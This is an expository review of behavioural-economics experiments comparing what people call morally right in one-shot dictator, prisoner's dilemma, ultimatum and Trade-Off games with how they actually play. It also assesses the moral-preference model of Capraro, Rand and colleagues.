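# What people say is morally right in one-shot economic games, and what their answers show about why they share and cooperate

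## The games, the survey question and the terms used

Economic games are small decisions about real money that researchers give volunteers to study why people share, cooperate and punish. When participants read the rules of a game and say what is morally right, most name cooperation or an equal split, but many people who play the same game for money do something else. In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) found that about four in five participants called cooperation right in a prisoner's dilemma, while about a third of a separate group cooperated when they played it.

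Behavioural economists first valued these games as tests of the assumption that people try to earn as much as they can. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) recounts that this assumption fails often enough that the search for a better model has driven much of the research since. Participants' statements about right and wrong are one source of evidence in that search, and their value depends on the details of the games.

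### Four games

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, the recipient, who starts with nothing and has no say. Capraro and Rand gave the dictator 10 cents, any whole number of which could go to the recipient. A purely self-interested player, meaning one who cares only about their own money, keeps everything.

Some dictators keep all the money, but many share it. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, 21% of dictators with $10 to divide gave nothing and another 21% gave half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology*. Confusion about the rules cannot explain much of the giving. Capraro, Halpern and Perc cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who had all correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most. They still gave away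 30.8% of the money on average.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players who both decide. In Capraro and Rand's version each has 10 cents and may keep them or hand them over, and if a player hands them over the other player gets 20. Handing over counts as cooperating and keeping as defecting, although the players saw only the words "hand over" and "don't hand over". The four possible outcomes, in cents, are these:

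| | The other hands over | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You hand over** | You 20, other 20 | You 0, other 30 |
| **You keep** | You 30, other 0 | You 10, other 10 |

If the other player hands over, you earn 30 cents by keeping and 20 cents by handing over. If the other player keeps, you earn 10 cents by keeping and nothing by handing over. Keeping earns you 10 cents more in either case, so a self-interested player keeps. Two such players earn 10 cents each, when they could have earned 20 each by both handing over. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs follow this order, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector.

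The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version used in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, four people had 40 cents each and chose how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubled the pool and divided it equally among all four. If everyone contributed everything, each person ended with 80 cents. If one person kept the 40 cents while the other three contributed everything, the pool of 120 cents doubled to 240 and each person received 60. The person who contributed nothing then had 100 cents, and the others had 60.

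The general formula makes the incentive plain. With *n* players, each starting with an amount *e*, a player who contributes *c* earns

*e* − *c* + *α* × (the sum of everyone's contributions),

where *α* is the share of each contributed cent that comes back to every member of the group. The dilemma arises when *α* lies between 1/*n* and 1. Here it is 0.5: a cent in the pool returns half a cent to the person who gave it and half a cent to each of the other three. The giver loses half a cent and the group as a whole gains one. A self-interested player therefore contributes nothing, and four self-interested players finish with 40 cents each, half of what they could have earned.

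In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, again used 10 cents, so if the proposer offers 2 cents and the responder accepts, the proposer earns 8 and the responder earns 2. The responder can instead state in advance a minimum acceptable offer, the lowest amount he or she will take, and the division goes through only if the offer is at least that much.

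Capraro reports that proposers typically offer between 30% and 50% of the sum and that responders usually reject offers below a quarter. A self-interested responder would accept a single cent, because one cent is more than none, and a self-interested proposer who foresaw this would offer one cent and keep nine.

However, a large offer in this game can be selfish. A proposer who thinks the responder will refuse anything under 4 cents expects to earn 6 cents by offering 4 and nothing by offering 1. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) distinguishes pure unselfishness, which brings the player no money whatever the others do, from strategic unselfishness, which may earn the player money if they guess the others' behaviour correctly. Giving in the dictator game, cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and rejecting a low ultimatum offer are all purely unselfish.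 An ultimatum offer may be strategic, so the proposer's motives are harder to infer from the choice alone.

### Why the games are played once, between strangers

If the same two people played the prisoner's dilemma every day for a year, a purely self-interested player might well cooperate, because cooperating today can lead the other player to cooperate tomorrow. The same player might also cooperate in front of onlookers who could be useful later. An observer would therefore learn little about why people cooperated in these settings, even if they cooperated often.

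Researchers remove both incentives by having people play a one-shot game, which is played once with an anonymous partner so that no reputation or later repayment is at stake. A player who gives away 10 cents in such a game loses 10 cents and earns nothing in return, so anyone who understands the rules and still gives must have some motive other than earning more. To check that players understood the rules, Capraro and Rand first asked them which choice would maximise their own gain and which would maximise the other participant's. The survey ended without payment for anyone who answered incorrectly.

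The design rules out future earnings as a motive, but many other motives remain possible. People may give because it improves their mood, or because they would feel guilty keeping everything. Capraro and Perc define selfishness by monetary payoffs alone, and they acknowledge that an act that is unselfish by this definition may be selfish if psychological rewards are also counted.

Even when partners are anonymous to each other, the experimenter set the task and will see the result, and participants may pick up cues about what the experimenter thinks appropriate. A demand effect is a change in answers or choices caused by such cues. Some critics suspect that demand effects account for much of the giving in laboratories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a field experiment that gives this view some support. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an accomplice of the researchers Jeffrey Winking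 and Nicholas Mizer pretended to be late for a ride to the airport and offered $20 in casino chips to a person waiting there, saying the person could split them with a man standing nearby. Every person kept all the chips. The result shows how much giving can depend on the setting, but not what causes the difference, because a bus stop differs from a laboratory in more ways than the lack of a visible experimenter.

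### Four questions about the same game

Much of the writing on these games assumes that an equal split is fair, though the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that philosophers might dispute this and that cultures may differ on it. Researchers can also ask participants what they think is right. Capraro and Rand gave people the instructions that players had seen, replacing only the final sentence, "What is your choice?", with "What do you think it is the morally right thing to do?" For the ultimatum game, Capraro asked separately about the morally right offer and the morally right minimum offer to accept. An answer to such a question is a stated moral judgement.

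It is easy to confuse this question with three others that a researcher might put about the same game. Take the prisoner's dilemma with 10 cents. A participant could say that handing over is right, that most other people would agree, that most of them will nevertheless keep their money, and that he or she would keep it as well. Nothing in that set of answers is contradictory. Each is about a different thing, and the literature has several names for most of them:

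| Question | What it asks about | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| What is right? | Personal norm | Personal normative belief, first-order belief |
| What do others think is right? | Social norm | Injunctive norm, normative expectation, second-order belief |
| What will others do? | Expected behaviour | Descriptive norm, empirical expectation |
| What would you do? | Own choice, as evidence of a preference | Hypothetical choice |

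A personal norm is a person's own standard of what is right in a situation, whatever others think. A social norm is what people believe others in their group approve of or expect in that situation. Capraro, Halpern and Perc illustrate the difference with a vegan who must choose between a steak for $5 and a vegan meal for $10. She may believe that most people would find the steak appropriate, since most people eat meat, and still pay twice as much for the vegan meal because she thinks eating meat is wrong. A researcher who had asked only about the social norm would have predicted that she would choose the steak.

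In the games the two often coincide, so a player's choice alone cannot show which one the player is following. Researchers have to ask about each separately. In *Personal and social norms in a multilevel public goods experiment*, Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues asked people what they thought one should contribute, what they believed others thought one should contribute, and what they believed others would contribute.

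A player's expectations about others matter more in some games than in others. In a dictator game the recipient makes no choice, so the dictator has nothing to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may be willing to give 10 cents to someone who also cooperates but not to someone who keeps everything. Such a player can sincerely call cooperation right and still defect because they expect the other person to defect.

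The questions also differ in whether a researcher can reward a correct answer. Researchers can check a guess about what others will do against those people's choices, and a guess about what others think is right against the opinions they have stated. No comparable check exists for a person's own moral view. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, warn that answers given without such incentives are open to distortion, because respondents may say what sounds good or what justifies their own conduct. They add that respondents who are asked about other people's opinions without payment may save effort by reporting their own. A stated moral judgement is therefore evidence of a personal norm, but may differ from it.

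To find out what a participant would do, a researcher can ask a hypothetical question or observe the participant's choices with real money. Both methods are used to study the person's preferences. A preference is, roughly, a ranking of the available options that guides choice, though economists and philosophers disagree about how closely it is tied to choosing. An outcome-based preference depends only on who gets how much money. It need not be selfish. A dictator who gives away 5 cents because he dislikes inequality has an outcome-based preference, since only the two final sums matter to him. A moral preference is a preference for doing what one thinks is right, over and above the payoffs, as when a dictator gives away 5 cents because she thinks it is the right thing to do.

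Both dictators make the same choice, and both might well say in a survey that half is the right amount. To separate their motives, researchers need a case in which the sums stay fixed while the action that seems right changes. Capraro and Rand designed the Trade-Off Game for this purpose. In it, a person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total.

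### Four readings of the answers

When most participants say that cooperating or sharing equally is right, they may want to do it because it is right, even if they sometimes want the money more. They may instead care about how much each person gets, and call a division right because it fits that concern. Or they may be reporting a social norm, which is what they believe people approve of, without being committed to it themselves. They may also be giving an answer that makes them look decent or justifies what they have done or plan to do.

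## What participants call morally right, and how the question affects the figures

The four readings are explanations of the same few percentages, most of which come from one survey. Capraro and Rand recruited 369 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete short tasks for small payments. Participants read the rules of the prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game, the Trade-Off Game and the ultimatum game in random order, and said what they thought was the morally right thing to do in each. Capraro published the ultimatum game answers separately.

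Participants chose from the same options as players. The prisoner's dilemma had two options, and the dictator and ultimatum games had eleven, every whole-cent amount from 0 to 10 cents. For the proposer's role in the ultimatum game, Capraro asked, "What do you think is the morally right offer?" For the responder's role, participants named "the morally right minimum offer for you to accept".

| Game | Options | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
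|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Hand over the 10 cents | 80.7% of 369 |
| Dictator game | 11 | Give half | 88.8% of 369 |
| Ultimatum game, right offer | 11 | Offer half | 92% of 177 |
| Ultimatum game, right minimum to accept | 11 | Demand half | 72% of 176 |

Neither paper mentions any payment that depended on these answers. The two ultimatum game groups add up to 353 people, 16 fewer than the survey's 369, and Capraro does not explain the difference.

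The figure is lower for responders, plausibly because someone who names 5 cents as the right minimum is also saying that a responder should turn down 4 cents, which would cost the responder 4 cents and the proposer 6. A participant can think that the proposer ought to offer half and still think it wrong, or merely pointless, for the responder to destroy 10 cents because the offer was one cent short.

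The gap between 81% for the prisoner's dilemma and 89% for the dictator game is harder to interpret, because the number of options differed. A participant clicking at random would choose "Hand over" half the time but 5 cents only one time in eleven. In the worst case, if everyone who answered "Don't hand over" was clicking at random, about as many people would have chosen "Hand over" at random too. That would still leave a clear majority, about 61% of the sample, who chose "Hand over" deliberately. The questions about the rules probably also removed many careless participants beforehand.

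Participants may also have carried ideas from one game to the next. One version of the Trade-Off Game describes the equal division as a way "to restore equality", and because the games came in random order, some people must have read that phrase before judging the dictator game. It might have nudged a few of them towards half, but it is unlikely to explain agreement as high as 89%.

### What players do with the money

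Far fewer people cooperate or give half when their own money is at stake. Capraro and Rand report cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by subgroup. Across all subgroups, about 175 of 498 players (35%) handed over their 10 cents. Both this figure and the survey's 81% have a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the 46-point gap. But the players and the survey participants were different people, so the gap does not show how many individuals acted against their own view.

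In the dictator game, the usual comparison mixes two kinds of percentage. The 89% is a share of people, whereas researchers usually report giving as a share of the money. Capraro and Rand's dictators gave away, on average, about 29% of their 10 cents in one experiment and 28% in another. These averages put an upper limit on how many dictators gave half. If some gave exactly half and all the others gave nothing, an average of 29% would mean that 58% gave half. Gifts of any other size would make up part of the total, so fewer dictators could have given half. At most 58% of the dictators therefore did what 89% of the survey participants called right, and the true share is almost certainly smaller.

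Other dictators give about as much. Plaß's *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure* reports that Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) combined 616 versions of the game from 129 studies and found an average gift of 28% of the money. The 3,500 dictators, all of whom had understood the rules, gave 30.8%. Few dictators give close to the average, since gifts cluster at nothing and at half, as Capraro and colleagues note.

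Dictators' behaviour also changes with the options they have. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment in which John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, and $2.50 was an especially common gift. Another group could either give up to $5 or take $1 from the recipient. Only 20% of them took the dollar, but gifts no longer clustered at $2.50, and the most common choice was to give nothing. Engel had found that an option to take had no significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the same studies in 2014 and confirmed most of Engel's results, but found that this option substantially reduces giving.

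There is therefore no single rate of giving to set against the survey answers. The answers themselves also vary with the question.

### One right amount, or a rating for every amount

Capraro and Rand's participants had to pick one amount as the right one. In *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020), 313 people instead rated the amounts one at a time. They saw a fictional decision-maker share part of $10 with a receiver and marked each decision on a continuous scale from morally bad to morally good.

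Most participants rated gifts below $4 as bad and gifts above $6 as good. They rated the even split near the middle of the scale, as neither good nor bad. Only 16% rated gifts of around half as clearly good, and only 7% rated a gift of $5 as morally better than a gift of $10. Nine in ten people call half the right amount, which would be hard to guess from these ratings alone.

The two results are consistent if participants take "the right thing" to mean what a person owes. On that reading, a dictator who gives half has met an obligation and earns no special praise, while one who gives $8 has done more than morality requires, which philosophers call supererogatory. Participants who can name only one amount will give the same answer whether they think half is the least a decent person can give or the best possible gift. The 89% figure therefore shows wide agreement that half is right, but it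 doesn't measure how many people would think more highly of a larger gift.

Participants may also have given neutral ratings because they were holding back approval until they knew more about the receiver. After each rating, Andrejević and colleagues revealed how much the receiver had given to somebody else in an earlier round, and participants rated the decision again. If they had been holding back approval, those who were most neutral about even splits at first should have raised their ratings most when a gift turned out to match the receiver's own. The researchers found a weak correlation in the opposite direction. Some participants do seem to have held back judgment on low gifts, since those who had rated them most mildly at first tended to become much harsher on learning that the receiver had been more generous.

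With a rating scale, the result also depends on which ratings researchers count as agreement. Plaß had 438 people in the United Kingdom play a dictator game with £2.50 and asked them how appropriate they personally believed it was to give a fair share, meaning either £1 or £1.25. In each of four groups, between 88% and 97% called it "somewhat appropriate" or "very appropriate", which is close to the American 89%, but only 54% to 62% chose "very appropriate".

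Plaß also asked one of the groups about low shares of 25p or 50p, and about 90% called them inappropriate. In this group, 54% rated a fair share "very appropriate", compared with 62% in the group that judged the fair share alone. Across all the ratings, the two groups did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that asking about low shares changed people's views of the fair share.

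### Judging as a player or as an onlooker

Capraro and Rand's instructions address the reader as a player who has just received 10 cents. Survey participants therefore imagined that the money was theirs, although they had nothing to lose. People with a stake in a dictator game and people who only observe it can reach different judgements, according to research by Croson and Konow cited in *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2010).

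Cubitt and colleagues studied how onlookers judge a free rider, a person who contributes nothing to a joint project but shares in what it earns. They asked 538 students at the University of Nottingham to judge imaginary pairs of people. Each person had 20 tokens. A token was worth £1 to a person who kept it, or 75p to each of the two if it went into the joint project. If both contributed everything, they would have £30 each, and if neither contributed, they would have £20 each. Person B always contributed nothing, while Person A's contribution varied from 0 to 20 tokens. If A contributed all 20, A finished with £15 and B with £35. The students rated B's morality on a scale from −50 to +50.

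In one version A and B decided without knowing each other's choice, as players do in the prisoner's dilemma. The students' average rating of B was negative whatever A did, so they did regard free riding as wrong. About half of them gave B the same rating however much A contributed. About a third condemned B more severely the more A contributed, even though B could not have known how much that was.

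The ratings changed a great deal when B could see A's contribution first. Only 4% to 5% of the students now gave B the same rating in every case, and 77% to 88% rated B more harshly the more A had contributed. When A had contributed nothing, the students on average thought it mildly praiseworthy for B to contribute nothing too.

In Capraro and Rand's study, the 81% of participants who called cooperation right in the prisoner's dilemma did not know what the other player would do. Many of them may have pictured a partner who would also hand over the money. Had they known that the partner was keeping it, a good number would probably have answered differently.

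How the project was described also mattered. For some students, the tokens started in the joint project, and B withdrew all 20 instead of failing to contribute them. The students condemned B less for this, although both people ended up with the same money as in the other version. Keeping the 10 cents in Capraro and Rand's prisoner's dilemma resembles failing to contribute, so fewer people might call cooperation right if the money started in a shared pool and each player could take some out.

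Judgements of sharing also depend on what people know about the other person. In the study by Andrejević and colleagues, participants moved their ratings by an average of 17% of the scale after learning how the receiver had treated somebody else, and in 22% of cases they moved from one side of the scale to the other. 78% of participants approved of gifts that were similar to what the receiver had given. Participants in an anonymous game may agree so readily on an equal split partly because they know nothing about the other person that would justify a different one.

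### When an equal split reduces the total

In the dictator game, the two people receive 10 cents in total however the dictator divides the money, so a participant who mainly wants to maximize the total has no reason to object to an equal split. Disagreement between participants who value equality and those who value a larger total can appear only in a game where the two goals conflict.

Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, used such a game with students in Bonn. Dictators faced 36 choices between two options. Option A always earned the dictator more. Option B cost the dictator 10 tokens, worth 10 euro cents, and either added to the recipient's money or destroyed some of it. Two of the choices show how far apart people's principles can be:

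| | Option A: dictator, recipient | Option B: dictator, recipient | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient gains** | 110, 120 | 100, 204 | Total rises by 74, gap widens by 94 |
| **Recipient loses** | 90, 180 | 80, 96 | Total falls by 94, gap narrows by 74 |

Some of the students went through all 36 choices beforehand and said which option they found morally right. They did not yet know whether they would be dictators or recipients, so they could not tailor their answers to a role. Kurschilgen used these answers to classify the 83 future dictators whose later choices were consistent. Of these, 47% favoured raising the total, 18% favoured equality, and another 18% favoured giving the poorer person as much as possible, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Another 14% thought it right to choose whatever earned the dictator most.

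Fewer than half of the students agreed on any one principle, whereas 89% of the Americans had agreed on one amount. The most obvious reason is the conflict between equality and the total, though the samples differ in other ways too. Capraro and Rand's own survey fits this explanation. In the Trade-Off Game, where the equal division has a smaller total, 77% called the equal division right under one set of labels, and 86% called the unequal division with the larger total right under another. People agree most strongly on half in a game where the dictator's own gain is the only reason to give less.

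### Asking before or after the choice, with or without payment

Participants who have just kept most of the money might call a fair share less important than they would have beforehand. Plaß tested whether timing mattered by asking some participants before they divided the £2.50 and others afterwards. Of those asked before, 97% called a fair share appropriate, compared with 95% of those asked afterwards. When dividing the money, 78% of the first group and 74% of the second chose a fair share. Neither difference was statistically significant.

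Kurschilgen, by contrast, found that a moral question can change what people do next. Students who had first said which options were right gave up 71 tokens on average in the game, compared with 37 for students who had not answered any moral questions. Differences between the two experiments may explain why their results differ. Kurschilgen's students judged all 36 choices and saw their earlier answers on the screen while they played. Plaß's participants answered briefly about a single kind of choice, and everyone in that experiment answered at some point. A long, visible exercise may well have a large effect even if a short question has little. Researchers who want to know how people play without prompting therefore have a reason to put the moral question and the real game to separate groups, as Capraro and Rand did.

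Researchers can reward accuracy only when participants guess what other people think. Plaß offered most participants 25p if they correctly named the most common opinion in the sample. In the main group with this reward, 41% got it right, compared with 28% in a group with no reward. Participants' own opinions, for which Plaß never paid, did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results leave open whether participants were candid about their own opinions. On that point, Plaß cites experiments by Aycinena and colleagues, who concluded that this method of asking does not in itself push people towards answers that sound good.

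Kurschilgen also worried that unpaid answers might be careless or biased. Carelessness would add noise to the results without shifting them in any particular direction. Bias could shift them, because students who expected to become dictators might play down their duties to avoid committing themselves, or might give the answer they thought others expected.

To check the second possibility, Kurschilgen compared students who had seen how earlier dictators behaved with students who had not. The earlier dictators had mostly been selfish, yet the two groups' moral opinions did not differ significantly. Kurschilgen took this as a sign that the answers were close to people's real views. The test is weaker than it looks, because a student who wanted to give the socially approved answer would have learned little about it from seeing what earlier dictators did.

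Payment for taking part seems to matter less. Cubitt and colleagues invited students to take part, entering half of them in a draw for two £50 prizes and offering the rest nothing. The draw raised the number who completed the questionnaire from 232 to 306, but the two groups' ratings of the free rider did not differ significantly.

### Earned money and other samples

The dictator in the survey did nothing to earn the 10 cents. A meta-analysis by Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022), *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, found that real dictators give more when they have not earned the money. The effect of earning may vary between communities. In experiments with earned and unearned income in villages in western Kenya, Jakiela (2014) found that, on the whole, people did not give more weight to others whose effort had increased the sum to be shared. However, villagers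 who were more educated or lived closer to the road did reward effort.

Both studies measured what people did with money, so they offer only indirect evidence about what people would call right. But someone who thinks that workers deserve what they earn could easily say that giving half of a windfall is right and that the dictator may keep more of a wage. We therefore can't assume that the 89% applies to earned money without asking people about it.

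Plaß's British experiment is the closest comparison with the American answers, though not an exact replication. Plaß asked what was "appropriate", counted a gift of 40% as a fair share along with half, and used a four-point scale. The similar percentages suggest that approval of roughly equal division is not limited to American users of Mechanical Turk. They cannot confirm the American figure itself, because the changes in country and question might have shifted the result in opposite directions.

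Plaß's participants also acted more in line with their stated views than the American figures would suggest. Depending on the group, between 72% and 80% gave a fair share, and the average gift was about 40% of the money. Some of the extra generosity may come from the list of options. The smallest gift on offer was 25p, so dictators could not keep everything. They also could not give 75p, an amount between the low shares and the fair ones, so anyone who would have given that had to give less or more. Every participant chose as a dictator before learning who would actually fill that role, but this probably does not explain the extra generosity. In a preliminary test in which participants knew their roles from the start, 72% of dictators gave a fair share, compared with 74% in the main version.

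## The view that people want to do what is right

The simplest explanation of the survey answers is that people mean them and want to act on them, though they also want money. Valerio Capraro, David Rand, Matjaž Perc and Joseph Halpern have argued for this view in papers written in various combinations. Capraro and Rand conclude that people consistently want to do whatever they see as right in the situation they face. On this account, a dictator who gives half because it seems right might divide the money unequally in another situation if that seemed right.

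### The model

Capraro and Perc express the view as a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each available action. For a given person, the value of action *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *v*(*π*(*a*)) + *μ* × *P*(*a*).

In the first term, *π*(*a*) is the money the person earns from the action, and *v* is how much those earnings are worth to them. In the second term, *P*(*a*) is how right the person thinks the action is, and *μ* is how much they care about doing what is right. The person chooses the action with the highest total.

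In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the 10 cents always earns a player 10 cents more than handing them over. Suppose a cent is worth one unit to a player who rates handing over at +1 and keeping at −1. Handing over is then better by 2*μ* units morally and worse by 10 units financially, so the player hands over the money if *μ* is above 5. A player with the same moral opinion but a *μ* of 3 keeps the money. The formula is therefore consistent with 81% of people calling cooperation right while only about a third cooperate.

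It also implies that people will act on their moral views less often when doing so costs them more money. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016), the same people played prisoner's dilemmas for different stakes and cooperated more when the stakes were lower. This held regardless of the absolute size of the stakes, so people seem to have compared how much money cooperating would cost them in each game with what it would cost in the others, and the formula doesn't account for that comparison.

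Capraro and Perc propose estimating the formula by asking people how right they think each action is, then using those ratings and the payoffs to predict choices in a regression. The weight on the ratings gives the average *μ*. Without some such measurement, a researcher could explain any choice by saying that the player must have thought it right. Capraro, Halpern and Perc point out that this formula and several similar ones are consistent with every experimental pattern they review, but that is weak evidence for a formula with a term as flexible as *P*.

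### What payoffs alone cannot explain

If two situations offer the same sums of money, a person with an outcome-based preference should make the same choice in both. Capraro, Halpern and Perc accept that such preferences explain much behaviour, including giving in the dictator game and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They base their case for moral preferences on behaviour that outcome-based preferences cannot explain.

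One example comes from the sender-receiver game, in which one player has private information and sends another player a message about it, which may be false. In some versions, a lie would benefit both players equally. Anyone who cares about money, equality or the total payoff should then lie, yet a significant proportion of people tell the truth. Capraro and Perc add that people who tell the truth in such cases also tend to give more in the dictator game and cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. A wish to do the right thing can explain this link, but a concern for other people's earnings can't, because telling the truth leaves the other player with less money.

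Some dictators who share when they have to play would rather not play at all. In one experiment that Capraro, Halpern and Perc describe, some dictators paid $1 to avoid the game, even though they could have played, given nothing and kept that dollar. This fits the moral model if people think that leaving is less wrong than staying and giving nothing. But someone who wanted the recipient to have a fair share would be unlikely to pay to avoid giving it, so the result fits at least as well with the idea that people look for excuses.

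### The Trade-Off Game

Capraro and Rand wanted a choice in which the right thing to do was unclear, so that a change of wording could settle it. In their Trade-Off Game, one person chooses between two divisions, and the other two people have no say. The amounts are in cents:

| | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal division** | 13 | 13 | 13 | 39 |
| **Unequal division** | 15 | 23 | 13 | 51 |

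Some participants read that all three people started with 13 cents. They could "be nice", which added 2 cents to their own money and 10 to the second person's, or not be nice, which changed nothing. Other participants read that the three people started with 15, 23 and 13 cents. They could "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to make all three amounts equal, or not be nice, which changed nothing. Both groups chose between the same two divisions, but "nice" described the one with the larger total for the first group and the equal one for the second.

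Each participant also played a second game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. If people cooperate because they dislike inequality, cooperators should favour the equal division whatever its label. If they cooperate because they want a larger total, cooperators should favour the unequal division whatever its label. If they cooperate because they think it is right, they should tend to choose whichever division is labelled nice.

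In the first experiment, with 498 people, 47.2% chose equality when it was the nice option and only 5.6% when it was not. The link with cooperation also reversed. When equality was nice, 49.1% of those who chose it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 22.7% of those who chose the larger total. When the larger total was nice, the people who chose it were the more cooperative ones. The same reversal appeared in three further experiments that used versions of the dictator game:

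| Second game and what it measured | Option with the favourable label | People who chose it | People who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | Equality | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| | Larger total | 36.3% | 14.5% |
| Dictator game: share of money given | Equality | 40.1% | 18.7% |
| | Larger total | 30.0% | 17.2% |
| Dictator game, with "fair" and "generous" as labels: share of money given | Equality | 36.7% | 18.6% |
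| | Larger total | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| Dictator game with taking: share of money left for the recipient | Equality | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| | Larger total | 26.7% | 8.9% |

In every row, the people who went along with the label were more generous or cooperative than those who did not. The 14.5% in the prisoner's dilemma is uncertain because it is based on only about 14 people, since few chose equality when the larger total was labelled nice. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but the reversal as a whole is significant in all four experiments.

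Capraro and Rand ran the later experiments to exclude other explanations. The word "nice" might make people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only because they expect others to be nicer too. The second experiment, with 379 people, therefore used the dictator game, where such expectations play no part. The third, with 263, dropped the word "nice" and called the equal division "more fair" or the unequal one "more generous". The labels still affected choices, though somewhat less. When the equal division was the fairer option, 55.3% chose it, compared with 22.9% when it was the less generous one.

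The fifth experiment provides good evidence that the label does not work mainly by suggesting what other people do. Its 496 participants saw the choices of five earlier players, four of whom had chosen the same division. Changing the label moved the share who chose equality by 37 to 54 percentage points, while changing the earlier players' choices moved it by at most 12. The link between the Trade-Off Game and giving stayed the same. The label may still suggest what others approve of.

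The sixth experiment tested whether the link between choosing the nice option and giving or cooperating came from a preference for acting over doing nothing, since both had always required people to do something. This time, 275 people played a dictator game in which both players started with 5 cents and the dictator could take some or all of the other person's money. The generous choice was now to do nothing, and people who had chosen the nice option still took less.

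A further problem was that the unequal division paid the chooser 2 cents more. In *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, Tappin and Capraro (2018) criticised the original design because it did not separate a preference for the larger total from self-interest, and because they thought the taste for action needed a better test. In a preregistered experiment with 801 people, they again found that giving in the dictator game was associated with a preference for the morally right option.

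Later work shows that the labels also matter when the chooser has no money at stake. In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, 2020), the chooser received 13 cents either way. About 63% chose the equal option when it was labelled "be fair", compared with about 17% when it was labelled "be ungenerous".

### What the survey answers add

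For this argument, Capraro and Rand needed the survey only to check whether the labels had changed what people thought was right. The answers confirmed that they had. Most participants said equality was right when it was labeled the nice option, and said the larger total was right when that was labeled nice.

Comparing these judgements with the choices in the first experiment gives some support to a formula with both a money term and a moral term. When equality was the nice option, 77% called it right but only 47% chose it, and choosing it cost 2 cents. When the larger total was the nice option, 86% called it right and 94% chose it, and choosing it earned 2 cents. The share choosing the nice option was therefore lower than the share calling it right only when choosing it cost money. The judgements and choices came from different groups of people, so the comparison fits the formula but does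 not prove that any one person weighed money against morality.

The survey answers also don't show why players followed the label. The label could have changed their view of what was right, which then changed their choice. Or it could have changed the judgements and the choices separately, for instance by making one option sound more attractive in general. Capraro and Rand rightly say that their experiments improve on studies that only correlate judgements with choices, since people in those studies may call an action appropriate to justify having chosen it. By varying the label, they showed that it changed behaviour. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that the label did so by changing moral judgements.

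If people have a stable preference for doing what is right, it's also odd that one word could so easily reverse what they think is right. Capraro and Rand say that their participants' moral ideal was easy to manipulate and not individual, but Capraro and Perc describe *P* as a personal standard that may differ even between members of the same family. The two descriptions are compatible if people hold fairly general standards, such as being kind and being fair, and use the wording to decide which option meets them. A person can be committed to kindness and still be unsure whether it is kinder to give one stranger 10 more cents or to treat two strangers alike.

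Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue more broadly that people have preferences over descriptions of actions as well as over the resulting payoffs. They call these language-based preferences and treat moral preferences as a special case. The same idea covers shoppers who see more of a difference between $19.99 and $20 than between $19.98 and $19.99. But if any description may matter, the theory predicts little until someone can say which ones do and how much. Capraro and Perc suggest that software that scores the emotional tone of a text might eventually help to estimate *P* from the instructions alone.

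### Morally loaded words in other games

Wording might have less influence in a game where people already agree on what is right than in the Trade-Off Game, which was designed to be ambiguous. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, tested this with a dictator game in which the dictator chose which of the two players got 50 cents and which got nothing. The instructions differed by a single word. Some of the 567 dictators chose between "steal" and "don't steal", others between "give" and "don't give", and the rest saw "take", "demand", "donate" or "boost".

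When keeping the money was called stealing, 29.5% of dictators let the other person have it, compared with 5.0% when giving it away was called boosting the other participant. The reported comparisons between groups imply rates of about 15% for "take" and "demand", 12% for "donate" and 9% for "give". Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 new people how right or wrong each of the twelve actions was. The difference between the ratings of the generous and selfish actions varied from word to word in much the same way as the dictators' choices.

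Most of the effect comes from the word "steal", which produced significantly more generosity than every other word. "Take", "demand", "give" and "donate" did not differ significantly from one another. Several earlier experiments likewise found no difference between describing a dictator game as giving and describing it as taking. Six words are also a small sample for judging how closely ratings track behaviour. The results suggest that a strong moral word can change choices even in a familiar game, while milder words may do little.

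"Steal" also implies that the money already belongs to the other person, and dictators may have been reacting to that as much as to the word's moral force. This would still be a problem for outcome-based theories, since the final sums were identical. Respect for property is also a moral concern. Capraro and Vanzo acknowledge that they do not know how the words change moral judgements, and that people might pay less attention to wording if much more than 50 cents were at stake.

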